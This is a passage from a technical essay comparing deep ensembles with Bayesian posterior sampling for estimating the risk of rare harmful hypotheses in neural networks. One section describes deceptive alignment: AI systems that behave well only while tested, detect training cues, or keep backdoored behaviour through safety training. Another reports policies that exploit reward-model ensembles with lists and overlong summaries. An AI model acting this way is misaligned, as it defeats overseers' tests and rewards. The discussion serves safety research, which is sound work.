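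HMC generalised worse than ordinary training only on corrupted images. On ordinary test images, HMC was right 89.6% of the time, the ensemble 88.5% and a single network 83.4%. The critic first questioned the sampler because worse generalisation would be surprising for a true posterior, but the failure on corrupted images has an explanation that would apply even to an exact posterior. It is therefore weak evidence against the sampler, and the disagreement between chains that Sharma and colleagues measured is much better evidence.

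HMC can give poor uncertainty estimates even on small problems. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks to 500 noisy points on a one-dimensional curve. HMC predicted the curve more accurately than variational inference in networks with one hidden layer, but its uncertainty intervals were too narrow, especially in wide networks. Outside the range of the training data, the intervals of wide networks almost never contained the true curve. Sheinkman and Wade suggest the chains may have explored the posterior poorly.

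The sampled posterior is a more trustworthy reference when the network is tiny. Balabanov and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units to separate two classes of points on a plane, and ran four HMC chains of 2,000 samples each. They compared the HMC predictions with those of ordinary 1,024-member ensembles on three datasets. The total variation distance between the two was 0.012 to 0.028 near the training data and 0.044 to 0.075 over a square ten times as wide. Chance variation in an ensemble of that size would account for at most 0.016, so most of the gap far from the data would remain no matter how many members were added.

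### Whether a sharper posterior predicts better

Being close to the posterior is only useful if the posterior predicts well. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) reported that it did not. In their experiments, averaging over the posterior gave worse predictions than a single trained network, and they got better results from a "cold" posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T), with the temperature T below 1

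At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Lowering T shifts probability towards the weights that already had the highest density.

Cooling reduces the probability of unlikely hypotheses by the largest factor. In the pressure-vessel example, setting T = 0.5 squares the three posterior masses and rescales them, which cuts the cracked weld's share from 1.25% to 0.02%. The predicted risk of a burst falls from 1.1% to 0.12%. On ordinary benchmarks, this change would go unnoticed or look like an improvement.

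A blog post, *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), questioned whether Wenzel and colleagues had sampled the posterior accurately enough to judge it. Izmailov and colleagues later traced the benefit of cooling to data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image. With HMC on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. They then reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' code and switched off augmentation. Cooling to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without.

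A plausible reason is that altered copies of the training images add information that the likelihood doesn't count. The calculated posterior is then too spread out, and cooling partly corrects this. Sommer and Rügamer also attribute some of the effect to the choice of likelihood for classification. On this evidence, cold posteriors are not a general reason to distrust the Bayesian average. But Izmailov and colleagues used no augmentation for the ensemble or for HMC, so the distances they measured may not apply to the many image classifiers trained with augmentation.

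### Why the posterior did badly on corrupted images

The results on corrupted images are a more serious problem for the posterior. Averaged over all corruptions, an HMC chain was right 70.9% of the time, a single network 71.0% and the ensemble 77.0%. Balabanov and colleagues found that HMC's probabilities on these images were also worse calibrated than the ensemble's and assigned lower probability to the correct labels.

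Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are zero (black) in every image. A weight attached to such a pixel never affects a training prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If noise makes the pixel nonzero at test time, each posterior sample multiplies the noise by a weight drawn at random from the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the weight to zero, so the noise has no effect.

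The data also did not determine the weight v in the earlier linear model. In a linear model, the random values of v cancel in the average and do not change the mean prediction. Most networks pass their sums through a function such as max(0, vz), which replaces negative values with zero. If v has a standard normal distribution and z is 1, the average output is about 0.4, whereas a network with v set to its mean of 0 outputs 0.

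The paper proves that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, and extends the proof to the small image patches that convolutional networks use. In its test on the handwritten digits, the posterior average did much worse with noise in directions where the training images hardly varied, but the single network did not. Noise in the directions of greatest variation hurt both about equally.

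Cooling improved performance on some kinds of noise, worsened it on other corruptions and barely changed the average. A better prior, which gives the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, though not on every corruption.

The fault therefore lies largely in the prior, and an ensemble avoids it by departing from the posterior. This suits photographs, where corner pixels rarely matter, but it would be dangerous if the unfamiliar input did matter. Suppose a pump controller can report a fault code that never appeared in the training data. Weight decay would push the weights for that code to zero in every ensemble member, so the code would have no effect on their predictions, which would remain confident. Samples from the original posterior would give conflicting predictions when the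 code appeared. Their average might be a poor prediction, but the disagreement would be a reason to investigate.

HMC's confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones slightly better than the ensemble's did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. When they were photographs from other classes, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853.

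### Adding posterior detail to each member

Wilson and Izmailov's ensembles made better predictions on corrupted photographs when each member included some of the posterior's spread around it. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this on film-review sentences, molecular properties and two sets of photographs. They trained each network 30 times and combined the trained copies into ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. They then replaced each member with a distribution around it, using three approximations.

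For single networks, the added spread nearly always improved the probabilities given to correct answers. With two members, some of the Bayesian versions were already no better than plain ensembles. With about ten or more members, plain ensembles were generally better on data like the training data. With 20 members, some Bayesian versions were still slightly better, but only on the molecule dataset. Drawing more samples from each distribution did not make the Bayesian versions as good as plain ensembles, but shrinking the distributions usually improved their predictions.

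The Bayesian versions were still very slightly better at out-of-distribution detection with 10 and 20 members, but their predictions on familiar data were worse. Someone who chose between the methods by ordinary test scores would therefore pick the plain ensemble and lose that small advantage in detection.

Jordahn and colleagues measured predictive performance, not distance from the posterior, so their result does not show that plain ensembles approximate the posterior better. They point out that their approximations were crude. Two assumed normal distributions, and two treated only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Jordahn and colleagues also tuned each ensemble member separately, which can make the combined ensemble underconfident.

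They also tried giving members unequal weights, chosen by performance on held-out data, but the best weights were almost exactly equal. This is reassuring about average predictions, but it does not mean that the members' basins have equal posterior mass, because held-out performance does not distinguish between networks that predict familiar data equally well.

Sampling around each member has done better than these approximations. Sommer and Rügamer report that samplers started from trained networks reached 91% accuracy with an 11-million-parameter image classifier, compared with 90% for a deep ensemble, and also gave better probabilities. On a small regression task, they report that an ordinary ensemble needed 35 members to match one chain of 1,000 samples. Part of the progress comes from samplers that move at constant energy, which *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch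 Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes as much faster than HMC at exploring network posteriors. These are also comparisons of predictive performance, and a sampler that starts from trained networks may miss any basin that training misses.

### What average distances leave out

Suppose an ensemble for the pressure vessel matches the posterior perfectly except that it lacks the cracked-weld hypothesis. It predicts a 0.13% risk of a burst and the posterior predicts 1.1%, so the ensemble understates the risk by a factor of nine. It still scores very well on both measures. Agreement is 100%, because under both predictions the vessel will probably hold, and the total variation is 0.01, far below the 0.074 between one HMC chain and the others.

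Averaging over test inputs makes a missing hypothesis even harder to detect. If a hypothesis with 1% of the posterior mass makes unusual predictions on only one input in a thousand, leaving it out changes the average total variation by at most 0.00001.

Both measures also compare only the averaged predictions. On some images, individual HMC samples gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. An ensemble whose members all gave 0.5 could match the average of those samples. If the label were "harmful", a cautious bound that used the highest probability of harm would be near 1 for the HMC samples but only 0.5 for the ensemble.

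The HMC reference is also unreliable for rare hypotheses. Even if its 720 samples were independent, a hypothesis with 1% of the mass would appear only about seven times, and the standard error of its estimated mass would be 37% of the true value. If the hypothesis had its own basin, and each chain settled in one basin with probability equal to that basin's mass, all three chains would miss it 97% of the time. When they did, an ensemble that included the hypothesis would score slightly worse on total variation than an otherwise identical one that left it out.

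## How rare hypotheses go missing or get the wrong weight

An ensemble with many members can still misrepresent a rare hypothesis. Training may reach the hypothesis too rarely or too often, and averaging can hide the one member that represents it. Checking each member's predictions will reveal some of these faults, but others can't be detected from the ensemble alone.

### Arrival rates and posterior mass

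Suppose a posterior has two basins. Networks in the safe basin have 99% of the mass and give an action a 0.001 probability of harm, while networks in the harmful basin have 1% of the mass and give it 0.9. The posterior average is about 0.01. If 70% of training runs end in the safe basin and 30% in the harmful one, a large ensemble gives the harmful basin thirty times its proper weight, and its average is about 0.27.

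If the two sets of percentages are swapped, the harmful basin has 30% of the mass, but only 1% of training runs reach it. The correct average is then 0.27, while a large ensemble gives 0.01. Five trained networks would all miss the harmful basin 95% of the time, compared with 17% for five posterior draws. A 95% chance of including the basin requires 299 trained networks but only nine posterior draws.

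The first error blocks a reasonable action, and the second allows a dangerous one. Adding members to the ensemble fixes neither error, because Wild and colleagues proved that the share of members holding each hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's arrival rate. Training a second large ensemble the same way doesn't help either, because its arrival rates are the same.

Retraining an ensemble with a different optimiser or learning rate can reveal wrong weights, because posterior mass doesn't depend on either. If the share of members that predict harm moves from 30% to 5% when the learning rate changes, at least one of those shares is wrong. This check works better for overweighted hypotheses than for omitted ones, because a change from 1% to 0.1% can't be detected without hundreds of members. Reweighting the members could in principle correct the shares, but it requires an estimate of each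 basin's posterior mass and can't restore a basin that no member reached.

### One point for a whole basin

Each ensemble member is a single setting of the weights, and its basin contains many others that fit the data about as well. Suppose every member ends at the bottom of the same basin, where the network gives a harm probability of 0.7%, or log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of −5. Suppose also that under the posterior, the log-odds across the basin are normally distributed around −5 with a standard deviation of 2. The posterior average is then 3.2%, nearly five times the members' 0.7%, and about 0.6% of the posterior mass is on weight settings that give harm a probability above one half.

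The average is higher because the spread becomes lopsided when converted to probabilities. One standard deviation up gives 4.7%, and one down gives 0.09%.

The ensemble members agree almost perfectly here, so comparing their predictions does not reveal the problem. One can detect it by moving the weights slightly in directions that hardly raise the training loss and checking whether the predicted harm changes. The members can still differ along completely flat directions, because each keeps its own starting value there, as with the weight v in the earlier linear model.

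### Errors that all members share

Networks with the same data and architecture tend to make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for ensembles of models that score another model's answers, but the algebra holds for any averaged ensemble. Write each member's error as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J members and the uⱼ are independent of it and of one another. Then:

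- variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The common error c does not appear in the second line, so disagreement would be the same if c were zero. If both variances are 1, increasing the ensemble from five members to a hundred lowers the variance of the error only from 1.2 to 1.01.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the members' outputs can reveal their shared error, c. If the true value on some inputs were higher by any amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the outputs would not change. Finding a shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a measured outcome.

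If the average correlation between members' errors is ρ, averaging J members is as good as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is equivalent to more than two. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, panels of four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The real figure could be higher, because they used another model's scores in place of the true quality, and they show that noise in such a substitute looks just like a shared error.

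Pairwise correlations can also badly understate how often every member fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 frontier models, proves that with three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose that all models fail together on 1% of questions, and that on the rest each fails independently 5% of the time. The correlation between two models' errors is only 0.16, and by the formula, five such models are worth about three independent ones. Five independent models with the same error rates would all fail together less than once in a million questions. The five in this example all fail together on at least 1% of questions, and five hundred such models would too. A rare hypothesis that every member lacks causes this kind of joint failure.

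### Reward models and shared pretraining

Most large models start from a pretrained base, so ensemble members share much more than a dataset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect on reward models, which score a language model's answers and are usually trained on human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. For each task and size, the 25 resulting reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data.

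Given 16 new candidate answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more likely to both score the chosen answer too high.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. On a summarisation task, they used the reward models to select the best of many summaries, and used a larger reward model to judge whether the selected summary beat an unselected one. With a single reward model, the selected summary won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%, more than double the improvement.

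Even the separately pretrained members shared serious errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score well with such an ensemble, about half its answers were lists, compared with only about 8% in the human preference data, where people had preferred lists no more often than they had rejected them. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, a reward for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. None of the members, trained from five random seeds, penalised these exploits enough to stop them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that optimisation pushes a language model far from that boundary, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

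Ensembles are still the main way to measure uncertainty in reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and the members of many ensembles share far more than a pretraining run. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models share one frozen Gemma-2B base and have 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Such members can use the base's features differently, but they all lack any feature the base does not compute.

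*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measures the loss in a model that predicts a robot's movements with five small output heads on a common trunk, so each ensemble member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Replacing the heads with five separately trained full models improved the ratio of actual error to ensemble spread by a factor of 2.0 on four held-out trajectories and 1.8 on twenty others.

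Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately, each with the remaining data in a different order. They measured disagreement as the gap between the members' average loss and the loss of the combined prediction. The fraction of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate runs, was about

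0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Members that share the first 10% of their training lose about 31% of the disagreement, those that share half lose about 63%, and those that share 90% lose about 82%. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network. LoRA members showed two to four times less disagreement than members that branched from the same checkpoint and updated all their weights.

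*Soft Specialists* takes a different approach to language-model ensembles. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, note that ordinary ensemble members "are not coordinated as samples of a posterior distribution". They train M adapters on a frozen base together, with the following loss for each example:

−(1/α) log[ (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ^α ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that adapter i gives to the correct answer. When α is close to 0, every adapter must fit all the data. When α is 1, training scores only the combined prediction, and each example mainly trains the adapters that already fit it. If two adapters give the correct answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first receives 80% of the training signal. Different adapters can then learn contradictory examples, instead of all learning a compromise between them.

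This could preserve a minority hypothesis that some of the training examples support. It doesn't help preserve a hypothesis that no example supports over its rivals, and the adapters still share the errors of their base model. An adapter that specialises in a few unusual examples also gets a weight of 1/M in the combined prediction, which may differ greatly from the posterior probability of the hypothesis it has learned.

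### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

Larger networks tend to disagree less with one another. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a large network already contains an ensemble. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. As the groups grew, their averages stopped disagreeing, even about unfamiliar photographs, because averages of larger samples vary less. Kirsch also found that wider networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less, at about the same accuracy, and that splitting large networks into sub-models restored some of the disagreement.

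Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations could fit the results. He also appeals to the theory of infinitely wide networks, arguing that all random starts lead to the same predictions. But in the version of the theory that He and colleagues used, trained networks keep much of their random starting function on inputs away from the data, so the theory does not by itself predict the collapse.

Greenblatt used a similar idea to defend small ensembles. If both are right, every ensemble member might give the pressure vessel a 1.1% chance of bursting. The average would be correct, but the highest prediction would also be 1.1%, when a cautious bound should be 80%.

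Larger networks may also disagree less because they are more accurate. In the comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by 17–37%, depending on the model family. The error that remained after combining the members fell more, by 32–53%. Disagreement therefore accounted for a growing share of the avoidable error, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text can be.

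Ensemble members do not always disagree more when distribution shift increases their errors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies ensembles of networks for graph data, such as readings from linked road sensors. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing as the inputs shifted and errors grew. In McAfee and Barnes's El Niño forecasts, however, disagreement rose as a simulated climate warmed and reliably indicated the growing errors. Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement is only weak evidence that the predictions are safe to use.

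### Whether diversity adds anything

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* reports that diversity among an ensemble's members, however it is measured, does little to help the ensemble detect unfamiliar data, and that a single larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect ensembles to overtake single networks at a large enough scale, but in their tests most ensembles still had a higher loss than one network with the same total size or training compute.

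Penalizing agreement between ensemble members did not help much either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried it, disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual members got worse and the combined prediction barely improved.

The case for diversity is modest for average performance, but rare hypotheses pose a different problem. A single network gives one harm probability for an action, and we can't tell from that number what the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis is or how much probability it has. An ensemble offers several candidate hypotheses, but the rare one may not be among them. General measures of diversity can't show whether it is, because members can differ in many ways that don't matter for harm.

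One way to get more relevant differences is to combine models from different developers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends this because near-copies of a model will seem to confirm its answers even when those answers are wrong. But models from different developers don't share a prior, so the fraction that predicts harm no longer estimates a well-defined posterior probability. Another option is to train a model to dissent.

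### How averaging hides a lone dissenter

If one member represents the harmful hypothesis, whether anyone notices depends on how the predictions are combined. For example, one member might give a harm probability of 0.9 while all the others give 0.001.

| Rule | One dissenter in 5 | One dissenter in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.006 | 0.001 |
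| Median | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Averaging log-odds, or equivalently averaging log-probabilities and then rescaling, is a common alternative to the plain average. Even with only five members, it nearly removes the influence of a single dissenting member, and taking the median removes it completely.

The plain average of 0.010 is correct if the hundred members are posterior draws and the user wants the expected risk. It is too low if training reaches the harmful basin less often than the posterior warrants, and it is unsuitable as a cautious bound. Users can easily find the dissenting member if they record each member's prediction separately, but not if they store only the combined prediction.

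Experiments measuring typical quality have given little reason to abandon the average. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, with the average at or near the top and the minimum reward generally worse. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on answers to school mathematics problems, and none clearly beat the plain average on the quality of the answers selected. But a rule that does slightly worse on typical answers could still be the better choice when missing a single warning would have very serious consequences.

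### Hypotheses that the data cannot separate

All the faults so far come from how people train and combine networks, but a harder problem would remain even with perfect sampling. Two hypotheses can give the same probability to every observation in the training data and disagree only about unfamiliar situations. Their likelihoods are equal, so the data never change the ratio of their probabilities, as with the earlier hypotheses about harm and recorded harm.

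Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a minimal example with two regions, A and B. A hidden fair coin determines every label in B. All the training data come from A, where the labels are unrelated coin flips, so after a million examples the exact posterior still gives each state of the hidden coin a probability of 50%. One example from B would reveal the coin's state.

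Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version, in which labels in region B match the hidden coin 90% of the time. The correct posterior contains two hypotheses, one in which a label in region B is 1 with probability 0.9 and one in which that probability is 0.1. On Young's scale, their disagreement is 0.368. The ensembles' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every network learned to predict 0.5, which is the posterior average and the best single prediction. But if label 1 means harm, a cautious bound on its probability should be 0.9, which no network predicts.

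Ensemble members converge on the same prediction for an unfamiliar case when the training objective has one best answer for it. When many answers are equally good, each member keeps the prediction that its random initialization gave it. The Bayesian posterior doesn't determine how much the members disagree in either case; random seeds instead sample what Young calls "the algorithm's posterior".

The most worrying hypothesis of this kind is that an AI system behaves well only while people are testing it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this deceptive alignment and notes that its harmful effects become visible only once the system stops cooperating, for instance after its situation changes. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves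 well only during training.

Suppose an ensemble has to predict whether a system is safe to deploy, and the prior probability that the system behaves well only in tests is 1%. A thousand clean tests leave that probability at 1%, because a safe system would have passed them too. If an ordinary fault had the same prior but showed up in one test in a hundred, the same results would reduce its probability to less than one in a million.

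Some evidence suggests that the hypothesis deserves a nonzero prior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, using the date in the prompt as the cue. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment is little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce the behaviour.

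An ensemble's weights on these two hypotheses depend on the biases of its training method. If gradient descent favours "this system is safe" as the simpler summary of a thousand clean tests, every member may learn only that hypothesis. The members could also share the flaw, reporting risks honestly only when they recognise a test. They would then look the same as honest networks in every test, so their agreement would not be evidence that the system is safe.

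### What an exact posterior would keep

Even an exact posterior cannot separate hypotheses that predict the same data. The convergence result that Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 assumes that all hypotheses predict different data. In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, they argue for safety relative to the Bayesian posterior, not relative to the truth, and they exclude harms from honest mistakes that more data would have prevented. If the prior probability of a dangerous hypothesis is one in a billion and the data don't bear on it, its exact posterior probability will also be one in a billion.

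The posterior at least keeps both hypotheses. A hypothesis with a 1% prior stays at 1% however many clean tests come in, so a cautious bound can still take account of it. An ensemble may drop the same hypothesis entirely, for reasons unrelated to its plausibility.

This reply is right about exact posteriors over hypotheses that someone has written down and given prior probabilities. People can then examine and dispute the 1%. The reply is much weaker for a posterior over network weights. Nobody chose a normal distribution over millions of weights as a judgement about deceptive systems, and we don't know what probability it implies for them. An approximate posterior that relies on gradient descent can also lose hypotheses the same way an ensemble does.

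An exact posterior also has a drawback, because it keeps every hypothesis, including Greenblatt's confusion hypothesis. Only the prior determines which of the surviving warnings to take seriously.

The other solution is to collect different data. One observation where two surviving hypotheses disagree does more to distinguish them than any amount of data where they agree. In Young's noisy example, one label from region B has a 90% chance of raising the probability of the correct state from 50% to 90%. Waiting for such data to turn up by chance takes far longer. If one training example in a million came from B, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty would remain after 780,000 examples.

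If a system recognises tests, though, the useful test is one it mistakes for real use. *Risks from Learned Optimization* considers whether developers could remove every detectable difference between training and deployment, and notes that they would then have to keep the system away from any problem it could not have encountered in training.

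## When a fuller approximation of the posterior is worth its cost

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, but several methods come closer to it than an ensemble does. The one that needs the least computation applies Bayes' rule to a small part of the model and runs on one computer, while the most ambitious is a design that nobody has fully built. These methods recover different parts of what an ensemble misses, so the choice depends on where the rare hypothesis is likely to be.

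### Bayesian inference on a small part of the model

Developers often have a large network already and want to know whether its internal state shows that a proposed action is harmful. A reporter is a small model that learns to read this from the internal state. The simplest reporter is a logistic regression, and sampling its posterior takes five steps:

1. Run each labelled example through the large network, keeping that network's weights frozen, and record the internal state as a list of numbers φ(x).
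2. Choose a prior for the reporter's weights w, usually normal with mean 0 and variance σ².
3. Let the reporter's harm probability be s(w·φ(x)), where w·φ(x) is the weighted sum of the recorded numbers and s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).
4. Draw many values of w from the posterior, whose logarithm is Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − |w|²/2σ², plus a constant.
5. For a new action, average the harm probability over the draws.

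The posterior in step 4 has a single peak, so a sampler can't get stuck at the wrong one. With enough data, the posterior is also close to normal, and so is the distribution of the log-odds of harm for any new action. The variance of the log-odds is φ(x)ᵀCφ(x), where C is the covariance of the weights. This variance is small for actions that resemble the training examples and large for unfamiliar ones.

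Suppose the best-fitting reporter gives two actions the same log-odds of harm, −5, which is a probability of 0.7%. Used alone, that reporter would treat the two actions alike. But across the posterior, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first action, which is familiar, and 3 for the second, which is not. The posterior average probability of harm is then 0.76% for the first action and 7.6% for the second. In the most pessimistic 1% of the posterior, the probability is at least 2% for the first and at least 88% for the second.

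These draws take almost no compute, so the 1/N limit on an ensemble of N networks no longer matters. Greenblatt expected Bayesian inference on a reporter to bring nearly all the advantages of Bayesian inference on the whole network. This is plausible in the setting Greenblatt considered, where people train the reporter on easy cases whose labels they trust and then rely on it in harder ones, because the risk there lies in how the reporter generalises. Greenblatt also thought the approach would work for tiny networks, such as one with two layers of width 512. A transformer of that size has about six million weights, which the samplers described below can handle.

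In the same discussion, a commenter recalled that a researcher tried Bayesian logistic regression on a large DeepMind language model in 2021 and that it did not improve on ensembling for the tasks considered. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and rare hypotheses barely affect ordinary task scores anyway.

Training several linear reporters from different random starts is a poor substitute for the posterior because, with weight decay, they all end up identical, like the ensemble members in the earlier one-weight model. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) describe a better shortcut, which is to give every training example a random weight, refit the model, and repeat. In their simulation of a logistic regression with one input, 100 refits closely resembled 100 posterior samples. They prove that the refits' disagreement approaches the posterior's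 as data accumulate, provided the model is correctly specified.

This shortcut fails where data are missing. If a feature is zero in every training example, reweighting the examples can't change the feature's weight. The refits' predictions then agree for a new input that contains the feature, whereas predictions from posterior samples would differ.

Posterior samples have their own weakness on such inputs, because the prior largely determines the answer. If the second action's standard deviation of 3 came entirely from features that never appeared in training, cutting σ to a third of its value would lower the average harm probability from 7.6% to 1.1%. The user therefore has to justify the choice of σ.

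A more basic limit is that a reporter can't distinguish cases that the frozen network represents identically. If the network's internal state is the same for a sound weld and a cracked one, every setting of w gives both welds the same harm probability.

### Sampling whole networks

A hypothesis that needs different features needs different weights throughout the network, and Langevin methods can sample all of them. The basic version repeats one update:

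w ← w + ε g(w) + √(2ε) z

where ε is the step size, g(w) is the slope of the log posterior, and z is fresh standard normal noise. On large datasets, people estimate the slope from a small batch of examples, which adds noise that the formula doesn't account for. If the variance of the estimated slope in some direction is τ², the noise added per step has variance 2ε + ε²τ² instead of 2ε, and the samples spread too widely in that direction.

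This bias affects rare hypotheses most. If the batch noise is as strong as the intended noise and the posterior is normal, the variance of the samples doubles. The share of samples more than three posterior standard deviations above the mean rises from 0.13% to 1.7%, although the mean stays correct. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) estimates the variance of the batch noise for each weight so the sampler can allow for it.

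In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) avoid batch noise by using the full dataset at every step. They first train an ordinary deep ensemble, then start a sampling chain from each member. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 more, from which they keep 100 or 1,000 samples. They omit HMC's acceptance test, which would require very small steps in large networks, and accept a slight bias as a result.

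On each of six small regression datasets, the chains predicted held-out data better than the plain ensembles. Sommer and colleagues describe the total running time as about twice the ensemble's, but their measurements ranged from two to five times. The gains were less consistent on other tasks, and on one film-review network, sampling made no difference to the probabilities given to correct answers. The largest network had about 106,000 weights.

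*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* extends the method to small batches. The simplest version gave biased samples, because batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and it became unstable in larger networks. The final version rescales each weight to even out the noise and undoes any step with an unusually large numerical error. Sampling failed completely when those steps were not undone. Some bias remains, because the rescaling treats each weight separately.

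The largest network in these tests was an image classifier with 22 million weights. Compared with a deep ensemble, sampling raised its accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.3%, but it raised the geometric mean probability given to the correct label from 37% to 46%. Sampling also improved on the ensemble for a language model with 10.8 million weights. A language model with seven billion weights, small by current standards, is about 300 times the size of the image classifier.

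Chains that start from ensemble members mostly add detail within the basins that training has already found. Suppose ten chains produce 1,000 samples each, and one sample in ten is effectively independent, the rate that Sommer and colleagues aim for. If none of the 10,000 samples predicts harm, the 95% upper limit on harmful hypotheses within the explored basins is about 0.3%. But if the chains stay in their starting basins, they provide only ten draws of a basin, and the upper limit for harmful basins is still 26%. That limit applies to how often training reaches harmful basins, which may differ from their posterior mass. The newer sampler moved between separate peaks in artificial distributions, but that is weak evidence that it would do so in a large network.

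Starting chains from the prior avoids this dependence on training, but takes much longer. In *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025) ran many short samplers in parallel to see how far they could cut the time. Extra processors reduced the time only to a limit, because each sampler still took more than ten times as long as training one network.

They also tested stopping the samplers sooner. They trained small networks on 1,200 images of the digits 0 to 7, then measured disagreement on unfamiliar images, including 8s, 9s and pure noise. All the methods in the table except the reference took about as long as training a single network.

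| Method | Accuracy on familiar digits | Disagreement on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Long HMC run (reference) | 93.6% | 0.713 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 92.4% | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble of 80 | 92.5% | 0.133 |
| Short HMC runs on the full posterior | 78.4% | 0.598 |
| Short HMC runs near one trained network | 93.0% | 0.459 |

The ensemble of ten showed about a sixth of the reference's disagreement, and using eight times as many members hardly helped. The short runs on the full posterior disagreed much more, but they were inaccurate and also disagreed about digits they had classified correctly.

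The last row looks like the best compromise. Liang and colleagues replaced the prior with one centred on a single trained network, with a tenth of the variance. All the samples share this anchor, unlike the members of the anchored ensembles described earlier. The narrower prior keeps the samples accurate, but it nearly rules out hypotheses that need very different weights. At two of the original standard deviations from the anchor, the prior density of a single weight falls to two billionths of its peak value. With the original variance, it would fall only to 14%. The method gives a better warning that an input is unfamiliar, but is a poor way to find a rare hypothesis in another basin.

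### Training a network to generate hypotheses

The methods so far all sample a network's weights. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would instead use a distribution over causal theories. One neural network would generate the theories as statements about what causes what, and a second would use them to answer questions. An engineer could read and dispute a theory such as "the weld is cracked", which is impossible with a list of weights.

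The generator could be a generative flow network, which learns to produce objects in proportion to a given score. Here the score of a theory h is its prior times its likelihood, p(h) p(D | h). The network builds a theory one piece at a time, and multiplying the probabilities of its choices gives q(h), the probability of producing that theory. If each theory can be built in only one order, a common training loss is

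[ log Z + log q(h) − log( p(h) p(D | h) ) ]²

where Z is a single number that the network learns along with q. If the loss is zero for every theory, then Z q(h) = p(h) p(D | h) for all of them. The values of q sum to one, so Z must equal the sum of all the scores, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Therefore q is the exact posterior, and nobody has had to compute that sum directly.

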